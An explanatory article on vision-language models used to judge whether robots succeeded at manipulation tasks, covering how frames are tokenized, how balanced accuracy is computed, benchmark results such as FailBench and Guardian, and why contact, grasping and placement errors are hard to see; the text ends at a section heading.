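# Perceptual blind spots of vision-language models that judge robot behavior

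## What does a vision-language model do when it judges a robot?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are examples. Robotics researchers use such models, and smaller ones trained for the purpose, to judge robots. The researchers give the model a recording of a robot attempting a task, and the model returns a verdict on whether the robot succeeded.

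Researchers increasingly train a robot's policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into actions, on data instead of writing it by hand. This training produces hundreds or thousands of recorded attempts, or rollouts, and someone has to determine how each one ended. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a test of thirteen judges, gives the cost of watching them all as the reason researchers hand this decision to a VLM.

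### From camera to label

Suppose a robot arm is told to "put the cup on the plate", and a fixed camera films it for twenty seconds as it picks up the cup, carries it across and lets go. At thirty frames a second, the video has 600 frames, but a judge normally receives only a few of them. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes an open judge that takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other camera. Google's Gemini models take one frame per second by default, or twenty for this video, and Google warns in its documentation that fast action may lose detail at that rate. A slip that lasts half a second can fall between two frames. Several recent Gemini Flash models also have a mode in which the model selects the moments to inspect, which Google considers best for long videos.

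The frames then have to take a form that a language model can process. Such a model works on a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The usual way to include images in that sequence goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which cuts an image into small square patches and treats each one like a word. A learned matrix turns a patch's color values into a vector, and the network adds information about the patch's position in the image. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² vectors. A network called a vision encoder processes all of them together, so that each vector comes to reflect its patch's surroundings as well as the patch itself.

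Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 patches. It averages neighboring patches until a grid of 16 by 16 remains, and passes on those 256 tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). In most versions of its successor, Gemma 4, nine patches make one token, which covers about 48 by 48 pixels. The maximum per image ranges from 70 to 1,120 tokens, depending on the setting (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models merge four patch vectors into one token and put a written timestamp before each group of video frames (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Image and text then share one sequence. In the older Qwen 2.5 VL, for example, the patch vectors enter the language model's context just as word tokens do (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

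This grid is coarse relative to the cup. If the picture shows a table one meter wide, each of Gemma 3's sixteen columns of tokens spans about six centimeters, so the foot of the cup and the rim of the plate can share a token. This does not necessarily erase the detail, because each token is a vector of many numbers and can encode detail finer than its square. But resizing the picture can erase it completely. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the fixed input size can make small objects disappear, and describes an optional step that cuts the image into crops and enlarges them.

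The language model now has the frames in order of time, the instruction, and a question such as "Did the robot put the cup on the plate?" It computes a score for every token that could come next. Chen's judge uses only two of these scores, z₁ for "true" and z₀ for "false", and converts them into a probability of success:

p = exp((z₁ + b₁)/T) / [exp((z₀ + b₀)/T) + exp((z₁ + b₁)/T)]

The constants b₀, b₁ and T adjust the stated probabilities to bring them closer to the observed frequencies. In the released version, T is 0.9. If both b terms are zero and "true" leads by 1.8, p is 0.88. A value of p above 0.5 counts as a success.

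Other judges answer in text. In *OSCAR* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 received the task instruction and 32 frames and had to return a 0 or 1 for success, a progress score from 0 to 100, and a reason in one short sentence.

### Kinds of answer and their uses

The simplest label is a verdict of success or failure. Chen's instructions to the model use a strict definition, under which a dropped object, a wrong placement or an unfinished attempt is a failure.

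A graded progress score gives partial credit, which helps when a policy almost never completes the task. *RoboReward* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 and reports errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The model gave a 5 for "pull the drawer out" when the drawer had stayed shut, and a 2 in another rollout where the robot had opened it. It also gave a 5 for moving a toy monkey onto a towel when the gripper still held the toy in the air.

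A judge can also output a preference. It receives two attempts, or one image from each, and picks the one closer to the goal, so nobody has to decide what a progress score of 60 means.

These labels serve four purposes. One is to supply the numerical reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to favor actions that bring a higher total reward. For the cup, the judge might give 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the judge gives preferences instead, researchers typically fit a reward model, a network that assigns each attempt a score r, and use that score as the reward. They set the probability that attempt B beats attempt A at exp(r_B) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] and adjust the scores until these probabilities fit the judge's answers.

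Labels can also filter training data for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to reproduce recorded examples and needs no reward. The policy's behavior depends on which recordings it is trained on, so the filter keeps only those the judge labeled as successes.

Researchers also rank policies by the share of rollouts that a judge accepts. *OSCAR* ranks seven policies this way, using videos in which a generative model predicts what each policy would do. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) applies judges to the related decision of whether a newly trained version of a policy should replace the previous one. The last use is during a task, when the robot tries again if the judge reports, for example, that the cup is not on the plate. Navasardyan and colleagues observe that in all four uses, the systems typically treat the judge's answer as ground truth.

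### Origins

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, treat success detection as question answering. They cut recordings into clips of eight frames, one per second, and paired each clip with a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert the gear?" They fine-tuned DeepMind's 3-billion-parameter Flamingo model on human raters' answers. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo did little better than guessing on the data they tested it on.

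Their robot experiment had an arm insert gears into a basket and remove them. Detectors built separately for each of the six tasks were more accurate than Flamingo under familiar conditions, but they lost 12 to 48 points of accuracy when the researchers switched to a camera on the other side, while Flamingo lost 5 to 8. The researchers also used Flamingo's labels to filter data for imitation learning, and the resulting policies succeeded in 55 to 75% of trials. However, when Luo (2024) trained the small open model MiniGPT-4 for the same job in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, it was robust to rewording but less so to visual changes.

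*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) builds a yes-or-no reward for reinforcement learning from the score of CLIP, a model that only measures how well a picture and a text match. In a simulated house and on emulated Android phones, real performance rose with this reward, although a gap between the two remained.

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the use of preferences. The researchers gave Gemini-Pro or GPT-4V a description of the goal and two single images from the policy's training. The model wrote a comparison, then chose the first image, the second, or neither. The researchers discarded the undecided pairs and fitted a reward model to the rest. On seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to folding cloth, this worked better than asking for a raw score, but the labels generally became less accurate as the two images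 came closer in progress toward the goal. In the three tasks with a robot arm, the researchers made the arm invisible in the images to draw the model's attention to the object, so those tasks did not test whether a VLM can assess a grip. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) later trained the policy directly on the preferences.

Du and colleagues had already asked for a thorough study of false positives and false negatives before anyone used such a detector as a reward.

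### Counting the errors

A false positive, or false success, is a failed attempt that the judge calls a success, and a false negative, or missed success, is a successful attempt that it calls a failure. Counting these errors requires reference labels, the outcomes treated as true. They come from a person or from the state of a simulator, which records where every object is. Human labels have limits. In the simulated household that Du and colleagues used, people reached a balanced accuracy of only about 88%, because raters disagreed. In Chen's test, 65 of 200 videos from the robotics community were too ambiguous to label.

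The following counts are invented. A robot makes 100 attempts to put the cup on the plate, and 80 succeed.

| Reference label | Judge answers "success" | Judge answers "failure" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cup on the plate | 76 | 4 (missed successes) | 80 |
| Cup not on the plate | 12 (false successes) | 8 | 20 |

The judge is right 84 times out of 100, but a judge that always answered "success" would be right 80 times. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always answering "success" by averaging the share of successes judged correctly (76/80, or 0.95) and the share of failures judged correctly (8/20, or 0.40). The judge's balanced accuracy is 0.675. A judge that always answers "success" gets 1 and 0, an average of 0.50, the same as guessing.

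At the same error rates, a larger share of the judge's success labels are wrong when the policy is weaker. This matters for training, but balanced accuracy doesn't measure it. Of the 88 attempts that the judge accepted, 12 (14%) were failures. If a weaker policy succeeded 20 times and failed 80 times, the same judge would accept 19 successes and 48 failures. Failures would then make up 72% of the accepted attempts, while balanced accuracy would still be 0.675.

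Real judges can also err toward rejecting successes. *OSCAR* checks GPT-5 on 100 real clips, half of which people judged successful. The model accepted 5 of the 50 failures and rejected 17 of the 50 successes, a balanced accuracy of 0.78. A policy trained on its labels would miss many good examples but learn from few bad ones.

### Blind spots

How the errors are distributed matters as much as how many there are. Suppose a judge accepts one failed attempt in five. If the errors are random and independent, asking three times and taking the majority lowers the rate from 20% to about 10%. Now suppose the judge has the same balanced accuracy, but the failures it accepts are exactly those in which the gripper closed beside the cup. Asking again then changes nothing, because the same feature misleads the judge each time.

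An error of the second kind is a blind spot, which recurs whenever a particular physical feature decides the outcome. Blind spots are more dangerous in training because a policy can learn the behavior that the judge wrongly accepts. *Keep or Roll Back?* reports a clear case of errors that are not random, though they came from a success classifier inside the training loop and not from one of the VLMs. In one round of training, the classifier accepted all 36 failures, while every other judge accepted none of them.

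Five kinds of blind spot matter here. With the cup they could look like this:

- Contact and grasping: the fingers close on air beside the handle, but in the image they overlap the cup, and the judge reports a grasp.
- Spatial relations: the cup stands behind the plate, and from a low camera it appears to stand on it.
- Hidden objects: the arm blocks the view of the cup at the end, and the judge answers anyway.
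- Near-misses: the cup comes to rest against the rim of the plate, with its foot still on the table.
- Objects moved in slightly wrong ways: the cup reaches the plate but lies on its side, or the robot has pushed it there when the instruction was to lift it.

The kinds overlap. For example, a cup that the gripper still holds a centimeter above the plate is a near-miss, but telling it from a success also requires judging contact.

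## How often are these judges wrong, and about which failures?

FailBench, which Navasardyan and colleagues built from fourteen public collections of robot recordings, provides the broadest count of judges' errors. Earlier tests typically scored judges on a single collection, with one kind of robot, one camera position and one labeling method, so they gave little idea of how the same judge would do in another laboratory.

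### The FailBench test

The researchers screened about 30 collections of recordings and kept fourteen. Each had to show a robot carrying out a manipulation task, include the outcome of each attempt as supplied by the original collectors, and add a robot, a type of task or a type of failure that the others lacked. Twelve of the fourteen come from real robots and two from simulators. The tasks include kitchen chores, moving items between bins, stacking, clipping cables and assembling parts on a board.

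The researchers drew 2,197 attempts from these collections, of which 1,176 are failures. Three quarters of the failures happened unintentionally while a policy or a remote human operator was attempting the task. The rest are artificial, meaning that someone made the mistake on purpose or researchers later turned a recording of a success into a failure. Artificial failures can be easier to spot than ordinary ones, such as a peg that stops just short of its hole.

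Researchers inspected about a quarter of the attempts in FailBench by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous. They also left out several intermediate grades, including attempts that an operator had called "suboptimal" and clips that scored 4 out of 5 because the robot had nearly finished. These choices make the reference labels more reliable but remove many near-misses, so judges probably make more errors on unselected robot data than on FailBench.

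Six of the thirteen judges are general-purpose VLMs, and two are robotics models without special training in detecting failures. The other five, including the model that *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents, are fine-tuned to detect failures or score attempts. Models that accept video got the clip, and the others got 32 evenly spaced frames. Two of the collections offer only images of the start and the end.

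The averages below give each collection equal weight. They cover thirteen collections, because the fourteenth contains only failures and so has no balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Type | Average balanced accuracy | Lowest collection | Highest collection |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | general | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | general | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
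| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Guardian | specialist | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| RoboReward-8B | specialist | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| RoboFAC-7B | specialist | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The six judges not in the table average between 0.50 and 0.65. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the thirteen, averages 0.77, so it would misjudge roughly one attempt in four if successes and failures were equally common. Every specialist scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking.

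The collection without successes consists of 30 scripted failures in a kitchen. Gemini 3 Flash detected 12 of them and Gemma 4 31B detected 22. RoboReward-8B labeled all 30 as successes.

### Differences between collections

A judge's average is a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular kind of recording. These are the scores of the two best judges on eight of the collections:

| Recordings | Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
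|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistakes made on purpose in six tasks | 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Moving items from bin to bin | 80 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Picking, placing and pushing on a table | 139 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Household scenes with artificial failures | 100 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Policy trials in several laboratories | 100 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Stacking, inserting and folding with low-cost arms | 300 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
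| Fifteen kinds of skill under human remote control | 300 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Assembly on a task board | 124 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Differences of a few points between individual scores mean little. The bin-to-bin collection has only 13 successes, so judging one of them differently changes a judge's balanced accuracy by almost four points. Navasardyan and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash a second time on the same full-frame recordings, as the baseline for a test of cropped images. Its average score stayed at 0.77, but its score on recordings of robots under human remote control rose from 0.60 to 0.66, and it caught 17 of the 30 kitchen failures instead of 12.

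On average, the judges scored only about 1.3 points higher on simulated recordings than on real ones, and their ranking was almost the same. But their scores were closer together in simulation, so a test in simulation can hide differences between judges that show up on real robots.

Different judges often misjudge different attempts. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B both misjudged 27% of the attempts that at least one of them got wrong. Independent errors at the same rates would give an overlap of about 14%, so the two models share some difficulties, but each also correctly judges many attempts that the other gets wrong. Excluding RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, two specialists that answer "failure" to almost everything, only 59 of the 2,197 attempts were misjudged by all eleven remaining judges.

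### Visible movement and contact

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the differences between collections to the kind of evidence that decides the outcome. In their account, judges do well when the outcome depends on which object moved, and perform close to chance when it depends on whether two things touched or fitted together. If a robot told to move the red cup moves the blue one, the cup's color is enough to show the failure. The evidence that a peg is seated may cover only a few dozen pixels.

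The clearest support comes from the assembly collection, where the thirteen judges average 0.52 and none exceeds 0.60. The researchers found no evidence that the type of robot explains the errors, since the same judge did well on some recordings of similar arms and badly on others.

However, the researchers did not measure the pattern directly. The fourteen collections have no common list of failure types, so they could not count errors by type across the benchmark. Instead, they read a small share of the errors, mostly those of Gemma 4 31B, without a fixed protocol, and they describe the pattern as a reading of these samples. The assembly collection is also difficult for other reasons. Its parts are small, and the researchers suggest that a judge may need to know the board to tell whether a part is in place.

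Some of the reported scores also fit the pattern badly. In the household scenes with artificial failures, half of the failures involve the wrong object and the other half a wrong state or placement. None depends mainly on contact, yet Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.71 and GPT-4o only 0.57. That collection has just two images per attempt, which may partly explain the low scores. It seems safe to conclude that contact-rich assembly is hard for all thirteen judges, but not that every failure with visible movement is easy to detect.

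### Guardian's results by failure type

Pacaud and colleagues did count errors by type, for their own judge. Guardian is a fine-tuned version of the open model InternVL3-8B. It compares images from before and after one step of a task, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. On four test sets together, it accepted 91% of the successful steps and caught 76% of the failed ones, which makes a balanced accuracy of about 0.84. The share of failures it caught depended strongly on the type:

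| Type of failure | Usual way of producing it | Caught by Guardian |
|---|---|---:|
| No progress | The first image replaces the final image | 96% |
| Imprecise grasp or push | A simulated gripper closes in the wrong position | 89% |
| Gripper did not close | A simulated gripper reaches the object but stays open | 86% |
| Wrong object | The robot uses another object, or the instruction names another one | 85% |
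| Wrong final state or placement | The right object ends up in the wrong state or place | 61% |

Guardian caught nearly nine in ten failed grasps. This appears at first to contradict FailBench, in which Navasardyan and colleagues list gripper jaws closing on nothing among the failures that judges mostly miss.

The two results agree on placement, and they contradict each other less than they appear to. Navasardyan and colleagues also list objects released in the wrong place among the failures that judges mostly miss, and wrong placement is Guardian's weakest category by far. Both results suggest that judges detect an object's movement more reliably than its exact final position.

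"Failed grasp" covers both easy and hard cases for a judge, depending largely on what the failure leaves visible in the image. If the robot has to lift a block but the gripper stays open as the arm rises, the block is still on the table, and a judge can see this without assessing any contact. A peg stuck at the mouth of its hole is harder to judge because it has moved almost as far as it would in a success.

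FailBench contains some evidence for this explanation. Its collection of deliberate mistakes has 30 failures, ten of which are grasping errors. Gemma 4 31B, which was not trained to detect failures, misjudged only three of the 60 attempts in that collection, so it must have caught at least seven of the ten grasping errors. But a judge can also get a grasp wrong when the object doesn't move. In one real example from Pacaud and colleagues, the robot failed to grasp a plate and Guardian classified the grasp as a success.

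Guardian's high percentages may also overstate how well it detects real failures. About 2,000 of the roughly 2,300 steps in its four test sets come from the same procedure as its training data, although the tasks or scenes were new. In the "no progress" cases built from real recordings, Guardian receives the same image twice, and a judge can learn to recognize identical images without learning much about how real attempts fail.

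Pacaud and colleagues checked whether their artificial failures were realistic by running a policy on 92 simulated tasks and labeling three failures from each by hand. The natural failures had a broadly similar mix of types, which supports the choice of categories but doesn't establish that the artificial failures are as hard to see as the natural ones.

Guardian's results on FailBench suggest that artificial failures are often easier to detect than natural ones. Guardian scored 0.85 on a collection of artificial failures made by its own developers and 0.74 on another of their collections, which contains natural failures. It averaged 0.60 on the other eleven collections. Its success at catching open grippers is therefore weak evidence of how well other judges would catch them, or even of how well Guardian would on a different robot.

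### Why plain accuracy can mislead

RoboFAC-7B has a published accuracy of 80.6% on recordings of real robots, but its balanced accuracy is 0.53 on FailBench's sample from the same collection. Navasardyan and colleagues traced the gap to the number of failures in each test.

Their sample has 30 failures and 30 successes. RoboFAC-7B caught all 30 failures, but it recognized only 2 of the successes, or 6.7%, so its balanced accuracy is

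(30/30 + 2/30) / 2 = 0.533

The original test set has 960 failures and 244 successes, so failures make up almost 80% of it. If the judge has the same two rates there, its plain accuracy is

(960 × 1.000 + 244 × 0.067) / 1,204 = 0.811

This is within half a point of the published figure. A program that answered "failure" without looking at the recording would get 960 of the 1,204 right, or 79.7%. At the same rates, RoboFAC-7B would be right only about 25% of the time on a test set with 80% successes. Pacaud and colleagues separately measured a plain accuracy of 54% for this judge on their test, which had nearly equal numbers of successes and failures.

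An unbalanced test set can also make a general-purpose model look strong. The test set published with the ViFailback judge has 445 failures and 55 successes, so a model that always answers "failure" would score 89%. Qwen3-VL-8B's published score on that set is 90%, only about one point higher.

If used to filter training data, RoboFAC-7B would let through few or no failures but keep only about 16 of the 244 successes in its original test set.

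### Results for newer models

All the FailBench scores come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. Several later tests include current models, but each covers a narrower range of recordings.

The most direct comparison is by Chen, who tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on attempts from two of the collections that FailBench uses. One set contains 268 attempts with a low-cost arm, the SO-101. The other contains 459 attempts from several laboratories and robots. For each attempt, the models received only the first frame, the last frame and two in between.

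| Judge | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 arm | Balanced accuracy, several laboratories |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.933 | 0.778 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.928 | 0.791 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.919 | 0.739 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.925 | 0.744 |

On FailBench's sample of the first collection, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71. The difference of about 20 points may not reflect progress, because the samples differ. FailBench uses only attempts by the most successful of the collection's seven policies, while Chen's set includes all seven, and weaker policies may fail in more obvious ways. For the second collection, however, all four newer models scored lower on Chen's larger set than Gemini 3 Flash did on FailBench's selection, where it scored 0.83. That selection leaves out partial successes and a robot with a moving camera.

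Chen's results weaken any claim that judges fail at insertion in general. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 0.963 when judging 80 attempts to unclip a cable or place a colorful ring on a peg. A ring around a peg is much easier to see than a small part that is not fully seated.

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) looks more closely at the types of error. Guan, Zhang and colleagues had a simulated arm stack one cube on another or put a cube in a tray, and photographed each result from up to four angles. Their nine judges include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The simulator provides the reference label, so the label is the same for every view. The errors varied strongly with the type of failure and the camera angle.

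The study reports overall error rates for its two open models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B accepted 9.8% of the failures in the main set, compared with 21.1% for the older and smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. But in a separate set of 600 results, 62% of the failures that Qwen3.8-27B accepted showed the gripper still holding a cube above its goal, seen from one oblique camera. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share was 28%. A judge can make fewer errors overall while a single blind spot accounts for a larger share of those that remain. Guan and colleagues warn against treating this as an effect of model size, since the two models also come from different generations. They ran the commercial models with little reasoning and only one final image, so the study doesn't show what those models can do with a full video.

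*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) tested Gemini 4 Argon as a judge of 36 runs of a robot unloading a simulated factory line. Where the model gave a clear verdict, it agreed with the simulator 81% of the time, and it accepted 25% of the failed runs. With so few runs, one different verdict changes the agreement rate by about three percentage points.

Google's models for robotics have also improved, at least on Google's own tests. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that the model detects success more reliably than Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge on FailBench. Its successor judges raw video instead of still images, which is meant to catch slips and spills during the attempt. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that this newer model detected success more accurately than the others in the comparison. When sorting video frames into five levels of progress,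 it chose the right level 57.4% of the time, while guessing would give about 20%. Neither announcement separates errors about contact from errors about placement.

Independent researchers found Google's models less reliable in cluttered scenes. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested judges including Gemini 3.1 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on videos of a simulated robot trying to pick up one object among many. Each judge had to classify the attempts as a success or one of four types of failure, and the researchers concluded that the judges struggled to do this reliably.

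A current model can do better when it controls what it looks at. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan et al., 2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol to write the initial labels for a newer collection of about 2,300 real attempts. The model could request more frames, which it did in 60% of attempts, and close-ups, which it did in 30%. When people audited labels that had raised no warning, they left 90% unchanged. That figure doesn't cover all attempts, because the uncertain and contradictory cases had already gone to human reviewers. In the same study, eleven VLMs recognized task success well but were much less reliable at grading harm, such as a collision or a spill, and at counting the robot's retries.

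None of these tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also don't include a full FailBench run of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. It is still unclear whether current models can judge the assembly recordings on which all thirteen earlier judges did poorly.

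## Can they tell whether a gripper is touching or holding an object?

VLMs can often tell a full gripper from an empty one when the camera points straight at it and the object is rigid. They are much less reliable in ordinary recordings, where the gripper is small in the picture and may have missed the object by a few millimeters. In one simulated test, Google's Gemini 3.1 misclassified 47% of failed grasps as successes, but only 12% of other failures.

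### Why contact is hard to see

When a gripper narrowly misses an object, the gap between them can be tiny in the image. Suppose again that a picture 896 pixels wide shows a table one meter wide. A 3-millimeter gap between a finger and a cup then covers fewer than three pixels.

If the gap lies along the camera's line of sight, it covers no pixels at all. A camera maps a point at sideways position X and distance Z to the image position

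x = fX/Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. All points on one line of sight have the same ratio X/Z, so a fingertip can hover 2 centimeters in front of a cup and appear in the same place as a fingertip that touches it. Apparent size gives only a weak clue. With f = 896, a cup 80 millimeters wide appears 71.7 pixels wide at a distance of 1 meter and 70.3 pixels wide at 1.02 meters. A judge would have to notice a difference of 1.4 pixels without knowing the cup's true width. A second camera can reveal the gap, although Navasardyan and colleagues describe a judge that accepted a grasp when two of its three views showed the food still on the table.

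The fingers and the object can also block the view of where they touch. *NoContactNoWorries* (2026) describes a specialized network, not a VLM, that estimates whether a robot hand's fingertips are touching an object. The contact points were out of view in about 61% of frames. Using images alone, the network had an F1 score of 0.79 when the contact points were visible and 0.51 when they were not. F1 combines the share of reported contacts that are real with the share of real contacts that the network finds.

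Video often doesn't show how much force a hand or gripper is applying. *TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou et al., 2026) filmed people wearing a pressure-sensing glove as they handled everyday objects, then asked VLMs to compare pairs of clips, for example to say which bottle held more liquid. Four models, including Claude Opus 5, averaged 66.4% accuracy when the answer was visible and 49.8% when only touch could reveal it, about the 50% expected from guessing. The models still gave definite answers on the comparisons that depended on touch, and three of the four picked the second clip in 71 to 82% of them. The test used human hands, but a robot's grip poses a similar problem because a loose grip can look like a firm one until the object slips.

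A simulator can check contact directly. *RoboSemanticBench* (2026) counts a grasp only if a gripper touches the block, a gripper is closed, and the block either rises off the table or stays in stable contact for at least eight simulation steps. A camera shows the rise most clearly of these conditions, so the best visual evidence of a grasp comes after the fingers close, when the object either moves with the gripper or stays behind.

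### Failures from approach to release

A grasp can fail at any stage, and the misleading image is different each time. With the cup, the failures could look like this:

| Stage | What goes wrong | What the camera may show | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | The gripper stops in front of the cup | Fingers overlapping the cup | A view from the side |
| Closing | The fingers close on air or pinch only the rim | Closed fingers at the cup | Frames of the lift |
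| Lifting | The cup slips out after a few centimeters | A cup on the table, slightly displaced | Frames from during the lift |
| Carrying | The cup falls on the way | An arm that completes its usual path | A clear view of the gripper on the way |
| Release | The fingers never let go | A cup that appears to stand on the plate | A frame after the gripper has withdrawn |

In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) measured how often grasps fail at each stage. They had GPT-6 Astra control robots directly on twelve benchmarks and state the purpose of each action, then used the same model to label the results. About three in five grasp failures happened as the gripper closed. Most often, the gripper caught only a rim, tip or edge, or closed beside or above the object. About one in five failures happened after the gripper had secured the object, mostly while carrying it. Releases and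 handovers between grippers together accounted for only 1.5%.

Another 9.5% were actions with an already empty gripper. GPT-6 Astra kept making lifting or carrying motions after losing the object, even though it received new camera images after each action. The count excludes any failed grasp that GPT-6 Astra mistook for a success, so these percentages may leave out the hardest cases.

A judge can also miss that the gripper has dropped an object when it reviews the whole recording. In a kitchen video from FailBench, an apple falls from the gripper on its way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma 4 31B labeled the attempt a success, and its written reasoning described the apple as clearly inside the bowl.

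### Direct tests of grasp judgment

The easiest version of the question is whether a gripper in plain view holds anything. Amargant, Hönig and Vincze (2025), in *Sim2Real Transfer for Vision-Based Grasp Verification*, took 518 photographs with a household robot's head camera, which they pointed at the gripper. These are the shares that two VLMs and a small classifier built for the task judged correctly:

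| Gripper | Images | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 11B | Small classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Empty | 158 | 95.0% | 48.7% | 74.7% |
| Holding a rigid object | 150 | 95.3% | 68.7% | 86.7% |
| Holding a soft object | 210 | 78.1% | 60.0% | 82.9% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did well except on soft objects such as clothes, tissues and chip bags. It judged the gripper to be empty in 203 images, but in 53 of those the gripper held something, usually a soft object. The test also leaves out the most difficult failures, in which the fingers have just missed an object on a table. The empty grippers it showed were all fully closed, with the arm stretched out in front of the robot.

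Guru and colleagues tested those harder cases in their cluttered simulated scenes. They labeled 611 rollouts by hand, and each judge received a picture of the target object and eight frames from the rollout. The table shows how often two Google models answered "success":

| Actual outcome | Rollouts | Gemini 3.1 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gripper touched no object | 177 | 22 (12%) | 0 (0%) |
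| Gripper touched or grasped the wrong object | 157 | 10 (6%) | 1 (1%) |
| Other objects got in the way | 26 | 10 (38%) | 0 (0%) |
| Gripper touched the right object but did not grasp it | 159 | 74 (47%) | 8 (5%) |
| Success | 92 | 77 (84%) | 12 (13%) |

Gemini 3.1 accepted almost half of the rollouts in which the gripper touched the right object without grasping it, but it rarely accepted those in which the gripper touched the wrong object. Its balanced accuracy of 0.81 doesn't show this weakness on failed grasps because it counts all four kinds of failure as one class.

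Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 chose the label "grasping failure" for 62% of the real grasping failures, but also for 67% of the successes. The label therefore did not separate the two, even though the model appears much better at catching failed grasps. Its balanced accuracy is only 0.56.

Both models also reported contact that never happened. Of the 177 rollouts in which the gripper touched no object, Gemini 3.1 assigned 90 to a category that requires contact, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 assigned 79. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget did not improve their overall accuracy.

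Parts of the test's design may have contributed to these errors. A full-length rollout lasts about 20 seconds, so eight frames leave gaps of more than two seconds between frames. The simulation also stopped as soon as the robot succeeded, so the last frame of a success may show an object that has barely left the surface. This could explain some of the successes that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 missed. The instructions to the judge described a successful grasp as the gripper closing around the object, but the human labelers counted a grasp as successful only if the robot picked the object up. Gemini 3.1 may have accepted some failed lifts because it followed the instructions literally.

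Newer models have been tested with better evidence. Du, Kuang and colleagues compared models' verdicts with human labels on 400 single actions, 66% of which were failures. Each model was given the action's stated purpose and images from before and after it, plus frames of the lift that followed if the gripper had closed. GPT-6 Astra matched the human label in 79% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 78% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 73%. Always answering "failed" would have matched in 66%.

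The labelers then rechecked every action on which they and GPT-6 Astra disagreed, and they usually accepted the model's answer. Counting those cases as correct raises agreement above 90%. But the labelers rechecked only the disagreements, so they could not find mistakes they shared with the model. The 400 actions also include reaching, aligning and using tools, and accuracy on grasps is not reported separately.

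Without the stated purpose of an action, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell sharply, to 25%, because it answered that most actions were impossible to verify. The same movement can be an unfinished reach or a failed grasp, depending on what the robot was trying to do. A judge of a whole rollout usually knows only the overall task, not the purpose of each movement.

### The assembly recordings

Assembly is harder still, because a part can be in the gripper and next to its hole without being in place. The assembly recordings in FailBench come from REASSEMBLE, a dataset in which people remotely control a robot arm to put parts on a standard task board and take them off. Navasardyan and colleagues used 124 segments, each showing one action from two outside cameras and one on the robot's wrist. Sixty segments are successes, and the 64 failures cover eight types of action: approach, align, grasp, lift,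 push, pull, twist and release.

With so few segments, Gemini 3 Flash's top score of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so even the best judge may have done little better than guessing. In a repeat run on the same segments, Gemini 3 Flash fell to 0.57 and Gemma 4 31B rose from 0.58 to 0.61. The ranking of the top judges is therefore unreliable, but the thirteen judges' low average of 0.52 is harder to attribute to chance.

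A majority vote of the three strongest judges scored 0.55, below the best single judge. Cropping the video to the region that decided the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 0.57 to 0.59, because it corrected twelve verdicts but made nine correct ones wrong. This suggests that distracting surroundings were not the main problem.

Navasardyan and colleagues suspect that judges reward the approach instead of the result. In one error they inspected, the robot carried a bolt to its hole but turned it only halfway, and the judge called it inserted. But they give a single score for all eight types of action, so it is unclear whether a failed grasp on the board is easier to detect than a failed push or twist.

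### Three misjudged videos

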